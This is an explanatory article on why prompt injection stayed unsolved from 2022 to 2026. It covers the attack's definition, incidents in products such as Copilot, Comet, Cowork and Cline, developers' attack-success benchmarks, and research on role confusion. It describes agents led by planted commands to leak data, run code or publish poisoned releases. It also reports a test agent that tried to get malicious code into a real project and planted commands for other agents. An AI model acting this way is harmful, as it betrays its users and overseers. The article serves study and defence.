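# Why prompt injection stayed unsolved from 2022 to 2026: the competing explanations

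## What prompt injection is and what would count as solving it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An LLM produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker writes text, such as an email or web page, that the software passes to the model as material to work on, and the model acts on it as a command. The name dates from 2022. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security foundation OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

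People explain that long failure in several ways, and some of the disagreement comes from what each would accept as a fix.

### How an application feeds a model

A model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It adds that token to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. The application around the model supplies the starting sequence. The developer writes one part in advance, the system prompt, which sets the task and the rules. The user adds a request, and often the application also fetches text the user never typed, such as search results or a file. Ordinary code joins all of this end to end and passes it to the model.

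Many applications build the prompt from a template, which is the developer's text with blanks that the program fills at run time. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines one such format and describes the result as a flat token stream, in which the model has to infer which parts carry authority. Chat systems also insert role tags into this stream to label text as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Training can teach a model to give the tags weight, but no mechanism stops text under a tool tag from influencing the model's later output. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that the attack works because a model judges where a passage came from by how it sounds, regardless of its label.

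An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, so its output causes actions. Simon Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) describes the usual arrangement. The developer tells the model in the prompt that it can request a tool by writing a certain pattern, such as the name of a search function and some search terms. The model only writes text, and ordinary code scans that text for the pattern, runs the search and puts the results into the model's next input.

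### One message, worked through

Suppose a company sells an assistant that can fetch a user's mail and send mail on the user's behalf. One morning the user asks for a summary of the new messages. By the time the model writes its answer, its input has four parts:

| Part of the sequence | Who wrote it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | The task, and the patterns for two tools: fetch mail, send mail |
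| Request | The user | Summarise this morning's mail |
| First message | A colleague | Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday |
| Second message | A stranger | A polite enquiry, with a command in the middle that tells the assistant to forward recent mail to an outside address |

At the start only the top two rows exist. The model's first output is a call to the fetching tool. The code runs the call and appends the two messages, and the model then predicts what follows the whole sequence. A short summary of both messages is a plausible continuation, but so is a call to the sending tool, because training has taught the model to follow instructions and, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, to follow them wherever they appear. If the model writes the sending call, the code carries it out because it is well formed. Nothing in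 the call records whether the user's sentence or the stranger's led to it. The model then writes a summary of a meeting and an enquiry, which is all the user sees.

Every ordinary part of this system worked as its developer intended. Security engineers call the pattern a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Here, the assistant had the authority to send mail from the user's account, which the stranger lacked.

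Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, asked what a prototype phone assistant built by the developer Justin Alvey, which searched Alvey's mail and sent replies he dictated, would do with a message that told it to forward mail and then delete the evidence. Around the same time, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, built a test assistant on GPT-4 that could read mail, look through an address book and send messages. An email with a planted command got the model to send the command on to the user's contacts, so that it spread between inboxes like a computer worm. The test used mock mail and no real mailboxes, but it showed that a model would issue the calls needed to spread the command.

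The harm a planted command can do depends on the assistant's tools. When Willison tried one on a small translation program, it returned his sentence in pirate English, and he did not think this did much harm. Even without a tool for sending messages, an assistant that can display images from the web can leak private data. The command can ask for an image whose address contains the user's data, and displaying the image sends that data to whoever runs the website.

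### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

*SoK* (2026), whose title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper in computer security, gives what it calls the now-standard formulation. The model's input is a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩: the system prompt s, the user message u and the data segments d, which the model should treat purely as content. The attacker adds a text x to the context in pursuit of some objective O, and a judge decides whether the response R achieves O against the application's rules or the user's intent. The attacker looks for the x that makes

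Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True]

as large as possible. In the email example s, u and d are the rows of the table, x is the stranger's command, and O is the arrival of the user's mail at the outside address.

The two types of prompt injection are named for where x is placed. In direct injection, x is in the user message. In indirect injection, it is in a data segment, which is content the model reads while working. Direct attackers are usually users working against the developer, while indirect attackers are usually third parties, often with the user as the victim. Greshake and colleagues describe a case that fits neither type neatly, in which a victim copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot, unaware of the injection. The text is in the user message, as in direct injection, but the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim.

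Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, although people often confuse the terms. In Willison's definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model, for instance to get forbidden information out of it. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, and an attack that doesn't involve this joining is not prompt injection. *LocalAlign* (2026) adds that a jailbreaker controls the whole user prompt, while an injector controls only part of the input and can pursue almost any goal. It also uses "prompt injection" on its own to mean only the indirect type. OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, instead class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as the security vendor Pillar Security has noted. A buyer who reads "prompt injection protection"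 on a product page therefore cannot tell which attacks the seller means.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking use overlapping techniques. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but complied when it read the same sort of text on a web page.

### Where the name came from, 2022–2023

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside showed publicly that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task and print a phrase of his choosing if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do so. Adding a warning about such tricks to the developer's instructions did not prevent this. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which a visitor types query code into a website, the site inserts it into a database query,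 and the database runs it.

By its own account in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company Preamble wrote to OpenAI about the weakness on 3 May 2022, heard back within half an hour, and kept the report private until 22 September, ten days after Willison's post. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a post for the security firm NCC Group, repeats this sequence and credits Preamble's Jon Cefalu with the report. The phrase "prompt injection" also predates Willison's post, and Willison (2025) credits it to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who used it on 13 May 2022.

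Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never reads the text as a command. Willison wanted a similar separation for GPT-3, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but said he had no idea whether anyone could build it. A reader told him that one OpenAI model already had two such slots, and that commands planted in the data slot still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he did not know how to stop it reliably. By April 2023 he thought the two-slot idea would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to implement with existing models.

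Before February 2023, most people thought of prompt injection as a user misbehaving in a chat window. That month, a paper by Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and showed that a stranger could attack other people's assistants by leaving text where those assistants would find it. In one demonstration, they hid a command in a web page and opened the page beside Bing Chat, which then tried to learn the user's name and get the user to click a link that would send the name to the attacker. The paper reports demonstrations without success rates, and its attacks on a code-completion tool were much less effective inside larger programs.

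### Three meanings of "solved"

In the strictest sense, solving prompt injection means guaranteeing that no text x can make the model act on data as a command. Parameterised queries give databases this property. In the notation above, the attacker's best achievable probability would have to be zero, or too small for anyone to exploit. Willison had this standard in mind when he wrote in 2023 that plenty of defences were 95% effective and that an attacker would find the other 5%. Recent official pessimism also concerns this guarantee. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there was a good chance nobody would ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. The same month, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" and compared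 it with online scams, according to Fortune (2025).

A looser meaning of solving prompt injection is getting the attack success rate low enough for the intended use. OpenAI seems to have settled on something like this. The Decoder reports that the company called deterministic guarantees "challenging" but hoped that finding and countering attacks quickly would greatly reduce real-world risk. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm a success does and how many tries an attacker gets. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes benchmarks that report simple accuracy, because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 39% after a hundred attempts and 99% after a thousand. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.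 The success rate also depends on the attacker. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a trained defence that let through under 0.5% of off-the-shelf attacks, but up to 10% on a set of known weak spots when attackers kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries.

The remaining meaning is containment, in which limits in ordinary code prevent serious harm however often the model is fooled. Willison's April 2023 design is an early example. A model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and ordinary software stores its output in a variable. A second model has the tools and can refer to the variable, but it never sees the variable's contents or any other untrusted text. In the email example, the stranger's command could at worst spoil the summary, because the model that reads it cannot send anything. Willison called the design "pretty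 bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. David C recommends the same general approach and adds that an LLM may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

A lighter form of containment requires the user to approve each risky action. Willison expected users to tire of the requests and learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as they could.

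### The four explanations

According to the missing-boundary explanation, prompt injection stayed unsolved because language models have no instruction-data boundary, an enforced rule that text marked as data can never act as a command. The commercial-pressure explanation is that companies gained more from shipping agent features than from waiting or restricting them. The weak-testing explanation is that defences were tested against static attacks, fixed lists written without knowledge of the defence being tested, which made ineffective defences look successful. The judgement explanation is that agents have to act on untrusted text to be useful, and such text can deceive them as it deceives people.

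Even definitions of the attack lean towards one of these explanations. David C defines prompt injection in terms of the developer's mistake of joining trusted and untrusted text, then acting as if they were still separate. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls it a type of social engineering, in which a third party misleads the model, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

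Which explanation looks strongest depends on what "solved" means. If it means a guarantee against attacks, the lack of a strict boundary between instructions and data is close to a complete explanation. More patient companies and tougher tests would have exposed that gap sooner, but they would not have closed it. A reasonable objection is that such companies might have funded research into other kinds of model. If "solved" means a tolerable rate of successful attacks, a strict boundary isn't necessary and testing matters much more, because a developer who measures the wrong rate cannot know whether the product is safe to ship.

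The question changes most if containment counts as a solution. Willison published a containment design seven months after he named the attack, so the question becomes why so few builders used it. Commercial pressure is the obvious candidate, but the judgement explanation could also account for it. An assistant that summarises mail can keep a stranger's words away from its tools, but one that pays the invoices in an inbox has to use those words to determine where money goes, and a forged invoice can mislead it without containing any command.

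## The record from 2022 to 2026

All four explanations have to fit the same two kinds of evidence. Security researchers kept finding ways to attack products that people were using, and tests counted how many attacks succeeded. Detailed test results from developers start only in late 2025.

### Incidents in products

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email as background and leak the recipient's data through an image address, without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

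Two months later the browser company Brave showed a similar weakness in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Brave's researchers planted instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent fetched a one-time login code from the user's email and posted it where an attacker could read it. Perplexity issued a fix, but Brave later reported that it was incomplete.

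Leaks through image addresses kept recurring. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (2026) describes one from January 2026 in the email program Superhuman. A planted email could make Superhuman's assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them medical or legal, to the attacker's online form. This was possible because Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also accepts form entries. The company issued a fix. In May, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a related flaw. The agent could email its user without approval, and opening such a message could load images that leaked links to the user's files.

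Other leaks used routes that the developer had deliberately left open. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, the security firm PromptArmor got it to upload confidential files to an attacker's account. Cowork's network limits allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which hosted the attacker's account. PromptArmor first tried the attack on Claude Haiku, a small model, but VentureBeat reports that it also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

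In July 2026 Ayush Paul got the Claude chat assistant to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had limited the tool that opens web pages to addresses that the user typed or a search returned, which stops a model from writing private data into an address an attacker chose. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, so a website could offer a series of links and work out the data from the links the model picked. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following such links, which works whether or not the model obeys planted instructions.

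Some attacks made agents run code. PromptArmor reported in March 2026 that Cortex, an agent from the data company Snowflake, ran an attacker's program after a user asked it to review a software project whose description file contained a planted command. Cortex could run certain commands without asking the user, and the attacker had put the code inside one of them. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw.

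TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a 2026 attack on the agent Manus by the security firm Salt Labs. In early attempts, Manus recognised the planted command in an email and warned the user. Salt Labs then disguised harmless code with an unusual encoding, and Manus decoded the code and ran it on its server before warning the user. The company fixed the flaw after Salt Labs reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme.

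The attack that Håkon Måløy found in Copilot for Word could spread between documents. When someone uses a document with hidden instructions as source material for a new one, Copilot may alter the new document and copy the instructions into it, so the new document can spread the attack too. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before Måløy published, but as of Willison's post on 29 July 2026, no fix covered the whole type of attack.

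Researchers demonstrated all of these attacks. In the case of Cline, a coding assistant, someone went on to use one. Cline's developers ran an agent that sorted incoming bug reports on GitHub, the site where they keep their code. Anyone could file a report, its title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, worked out what an attacker could do with this:

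1. A planted command in a report's title gets the sorting agent to install the attacker's software.
2. The sorting job has no access to the keys for publishing Cline, but it shares a store of temporary files with the nightly release job, which does. The attacker's software fills that store with altered files.
3. The release job loads the altered files, which steal the keys.

Khan reported this privately, and Cline was slow to act. In early 2026 an anonymous attacker published version 2.3.0 of Cline, which also installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. Cline's developers withdrew the release. The attacker did nothing worse, but could have published much more harmful code under Cline's name.

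### Criminal use and confirmed losses

Confirmed losses are small. In December 2025 Willison worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused real economic harm that made headlines. He had predicted that coding agents would have a disaster in 2026 comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but in May 2026 he wrote that this had still not happened.

In June 2026, reports confirmed that hackers had taken over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to attach a new email address to them. This was the most visible criminal success of the period, but it barely counts as prompt injection because the hackers hid no command in any data. Meta had given the chatbot the power to reset accounts, and the chatbot did so for anyone who asked.

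Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills with internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 apparently mistook a real open-source project for part of its exercise and tried to get malicious code into it. Among other tactics, it tried prompt injection, hiding a command in a bug report for other coding agents that might read it. AISI said the attempts failed and that it knew of no real harm.

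The total harm is at least what these cases show and could be a good deal higher. A victim of the email attack described earlier would see only a normal summary, and a company whose files leaked might never trace the leak to an assistant. The harm also depends on what agents can reach. A 2026 Menlo survey, cited by TechRadar, found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to email but only 20% to financial accounts. An agent without access to money is a poor target for a thief, even if a planted command can easily fool it.

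### What developers measured

Most of the published rates come from system cards, the safety documents that developers release with their models. The cards use two kinds of rate. An attempt rate is the share of all attacks that succeed. A scenario rate is the share of test situations in which at least one attack succeeds, so it goes up as the attacker gets more tries.

The security firm Gray Swan found that strong prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports these figures and rates of up to 92% for models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It describes the attacks as getting past Opus 4.5's safeguards but doesn't specify whether any filters outside the model were on.

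Anthropic also tested the same model in its Chrome browser extension, against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 tries per environment. Attacks succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Most of the reduction came from better filtering, which scans incoming content for attacks and changes how the model behaves after detecting one. With the same improvements, the rate for the older Sonnet 4 fell from 13.8% to 2.0%.

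The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in a coding environment across 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later test of the same kind has 14 scenarios, so they are almost certainly the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

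VentureBeat also compared what three developers disclosed at that time. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but no rates for repeated attempts. Google reported only that Gemini 3 was better than its predecessors.

### One benchmark for several developers

The best comparison across companies comes from a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which grew out of a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on that competition. Its co-authors include staff of the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, and of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, three companies whose models the benchmark ranks.

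For the benchmark, people looked for attacks on leading models in 28 new scenarios. The attacks aimed at irreversible harm, such as data theft, deleted files or unauthorised payments. The organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. The results below are from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026). The Fable 5 figure is from the card's chart, as reproduced in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

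| Model | Developer | Chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
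| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. One attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than at least one of fifteen attempts against Opus 5.

Anthropic tested the Claude models without any safeguards outside the model, but tested other companies' models in their publicly available form, possibly with safeguards on. That difference could only have helped the other companies' models. On the other hand, the competition's attackers wrote their attacks in the first quarter of 2026, before Opus 5 came out, so Opus 5 faced a static test in which no attacker could adapt an attack to it.

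OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has a later result. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on and estimated an 8.5% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%, because this test used 1,810 attacks, including some from a spring round, and Sol's rate was higher than in Anthropic's card. If Astra's advantage over Sol were the same on the smaller set in Anthropic's card, its rate there would be a little over 6%, but that is a guess.

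OpenAI's in-house figures look much lower, with its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeding in 3.77% of indirect attacks on Sol and 0.21% of those on Astra. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, so Astra had already been trained against this kind of attack. The two tests also rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-Red's success rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna, the best of the three here, did worst by a wide margin in Gray Swan's test.

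Sol had a far higher rate in another test in the Astra card. OpenAI gave the models a browsing task that included a simulated message board, where posts urged the reader to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI lists this under unintended communication between agents, but it also fits the definition of indirect prompt injection, because the model obeys text it finds while working. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out the behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

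### Coding, screens and browsers

Anthropic also tests its models against adaptive attackers, separately for each kind of work. The table compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, both with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. Each cell gives the attempt rate, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

| Kind of work | Tries per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards on |
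|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

In the first two rows, the safeguards were probes, which inspect incoming tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork with auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls. The zero holds only with auto mode on. With thinking off and no safeguards, attacks succeeded in 15 of the 129 scenarios.

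Cowork always runs the probes, even for users who leave auto mode off, but Anthropic did not report a success rate for browser attacks with the probes on and auto mode off. Zero successes in 129 scenarios also does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of realistic attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

The coding attacker was also less adaptive than it sounds. Gray Swan's attack tool, Shade, learned on the same 40 scenarios with earlier models, then transferred its attacks to the new models. Anthropic's past cards also reported on a live contest in which people attacked the latest model directly, but the contest for Opus 5 was still being set up when its card came out.

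Models that resist prompt injection well in one setting can do badly in another. Mythos 5 came second in Gray Swan's benchmark, and only 0.45% of attack attempts against it in coding succeeded, but without safeguards 29.7% of browser attacks did. Sonnet 5 had the best browser result, 0.93%, but 6.04% of attacks worked when it operated a computer without extended thinking. Extended thinking had no consistent effect. It lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding and raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing.

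Results from these years don't form a single trend, because developers drop tests once their models do well on them. Anthropic retired the older Gray Swan benchmark, the source of Opus 4.5's 4.7%, because several Claude releases in a row had scored near the maximum. OpenAI retired two of its own benchmarks for the same reason. A test can also change while keeping its name. No coding attack worked against Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but 7.03% worked against the later Opus 4.8. The model may have got worse, or the attacker may have got better. Opus 5 clearly did better than Opus 4.8 on the same tests.

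### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For Opus 4.5, p was 4.7%. The formula gives 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100, whereas the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Other results fall short of the formula too:

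| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, browsing, no safeguards | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% |
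| Opus 5, operating a computer, no safeguards | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

The gap arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If each try against scenario i succeeds with probability p_i, the share of scenarios breached within k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. With more than one try, this is lower than the same formula applied to the average p, unless every scenario is equally easy. Extra tries add nothing once a scenario has been breached, and they add little against one that is almost never breached.

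Opus 4.5's figures are close to what we would see if each attack had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the situations tested and no chance in the other 37%. The average success rate would then be 4.7% on one try, 34% within 10 and 63% within 100. Other mixtures would also fit, including some in which attacks very rarely succeed in the remaining 37%, so the success rate could exceed 63% with more tries.

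Opus 5's results on operating a computer are the extreme case. About 15 of 2,800 attacks succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Attacks in that scenario succeeded about 7.5% of the time, and all 200 attempts in each of the other 13 failed, so the overall rate of 0.54% doesn't describe any scenario well.

So persistence helps an attacker less than the formula suggests, and finding the weak situation helps more. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually can't do what its test attackers do, since they don't know the details of the system and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That seems right for an attacker who targets one person. But, as Anthropic also points out, a single planted web page can reach every agent that reads it. That attacker needs only one success among thousands of agents, each of which sees the page only once.

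### Six thousand emails

Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to steal a secret from his AI assistant by sending it email. The assistant was a test installation of OpenClaw running on Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions were never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data out in response to an email. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and nobody got the secret. The challenge cost $500 in model use, and Google suspended the assistant's account because it was receiving so much mail.

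Willison, who reported the result in June 2026, said it matched his impression that developers' training was making these attacks much harder. He still advised against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed even though 6,000 emails had failed.

The 6,000 failures would put the chance of success per email below about 0.05% if the emails had been independent tries of equal quality, but they averaged about three per person, and many people probably tried similar things. Anthropic's test attacker had 200 tries per scenario and a tool built to learn what works. Against the same model, it succeeded in most of the scenarios that involved operating a computer.

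All 6,000 emails also targeted one assistant with one set of rules, so the challenge could easily have tested one of the situations that are hard to attack. The assistant lost nothing by refusing, so it could protect its secret by distrusting every email, which an assistant that pays invoices can't do.

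## First explanation: models have no enforced boundary between instructions and data

The simplest explanation for why prompt injection stayed unsolved is that language models, unlike other software, "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data", as David C wrote in December 2025. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, gave the same reason at a conference in June 2026. He said that a model processes its input as a single sequence of tokens, and that no reliable mechanism gives the system prompt, the user's request and fetched content different privileges (Infosecurity Magazine, *Infosecurity Europe*, 2026). Fogel works for the vendor Pillar Security, so he has a commercial interest in people taking the problem seriously, but anyone can check his point against how models work. In August, Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited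 Incidents* that OWASP's latest top ten risks to LLM applications still ranked prompt injection first.

### Why a database cannot run its data

Suppose a website looks up customers by surname and a visitor types O'Brien. If a carelessly written program pastes the name into the text of its query, between single quotation marks, the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and reads "Brien" as part of the command, so the query fails. In SQL injection, an attacker exploits the same error by following the apostrophe with valid commands.

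A parameterised query changes the order of events:

1. The program sends the database the command alone, with a placeholder where the name will go.
2. The database parses the command. It works out the grammar and turns the text into a fixed set of operations, such as finding the rows in the customer table whose surname equals the placeholder.
3. The program sends the name separately, and the database stores it as a value.
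4. The database runs the operations and compares the stored value with each surname in the table.

The database looks for commands only in step 2. The visitor's text arrives in step 3, so the database can only compare it with surnames, whatever the visitor types. This works without anyone having to recognise or predict attacks. According to David C, the database already treated instructions and data differently, carrying out the first and storing or comparing the second, so the fix only had to enforce that difference.

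### Why a transformer has no such step

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes a sequence in layers. In outline, a transformer does the following:

1. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called a vector. The word "forward" gets the same vector in the developer's prompt as in a stranger's email.
2. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates the vector at each position by adding up the vectors at that position and earlier ones, some with more weight than others.
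3. After the last layer, the vector at the final position gives the probability of each possible next token, including the tokens that begin a tool call.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split the sum in step 2 by who wrote the text. If T is the set of trusted positions and U the set of untrusted ones, the update at position c is

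Σ(j in T) α_cj · W · h_j + Σ(j in U) α_cj · W · h_j

where h_j is the vector at position j, α_cj is the weight that position j gets, and W is a matrix that the model learned in training. The two halves use the same W, and the model adds them together. If every weight in the second half were zero, a planted command could do nothing, but the model couldn't summarise the email either. The email's content and the stranger's command reach the output by the same route. There is also no earlier stage, like the parsing in a database, at which the model settles what it is going to do before the email arrives.

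Each token's vector carries information about its position, but that doesn't show who wrote it. Role tags are better evidence of who wrote a passage. Pant and colleagues object that an attacker can type the tags too, but the web version of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* points out that providers usually break up imitation tags before the model receives them, so the tags it sees are normally genuine. However, the tag then goes into the same sums as every other token, where other signals can outweigh it. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) compared this to in-band signalling, in which control signals travel on the same channel as the content they control. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the unsolved task as making role labels "semantically effective rather than merely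 decorative".

### The "inherently confusable deputy"

Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by having the program track who made each request and check that person's permissions. A stranger's request then runs with the stranger's rights. David C argues that language models differ because they are "inherently confusable". A model computes a tool call from the combined text of the developer, the user and the stranger, so the program has no single requester whose permissions it can check.

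In his example, a recruiter uses a tool to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the tool to approve it. The CV has to affect the score for the tool to be useful. The developer wants it to affect the score in some ways but not others, and the model has no separate input for the kind of influence the developer wants.

To contain attacks, David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule restricts the model from outside because nobody knows how to enforce a boundary inside it. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. He gives the same warning about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

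### What role probes measure

The design alone doesn't show how models behave, because a model with no enforced boundary could still learn one if training taught it to rely only on the tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, tests whether that has happened, using a tool called a role probe.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's internal vectors. A probe trained on ordinary conversations would be misleading. Text under the user tag nearly always reads like a user's text, so the probe could learn the style of the text rather than the tag. The researchers instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one separately in five tags: system, user, reasoning (the working that many models write out before they answer), final answer and tool output. Since the passages were identical under every tag,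 the probe could only learn what the tag does to the vectors. The researchers also added filler text to even out the positions, and kept a probe only if it worked on real conversations it had not trained on.

The probe gives each token a probability for each role. The paper calls the reasoning probability "CoTness" and the user probability "Userness".

The researchers then scored a two-turn conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the answers. The reasoning still scored 83% when they removed every tag. It scored 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, and its user score was 2%. Although the probe had learned only about tags, it was responding to writing style. In this model, text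 that reads like reasoning has much the same effect on the vectors as a reasoning tag, and the text's actual tag barely changes that effect.

This was one conversation with one model, and the model was probably a favourable choice, because few models separate reasoning from other roles as cleanly as gpt-oss-20b does, according to the web version. The broader test ran four open-weight models on user messages from 200 real conversations. The researchers moved the messages from user tags to tool tags, which imitates a command planted in a web page.

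| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
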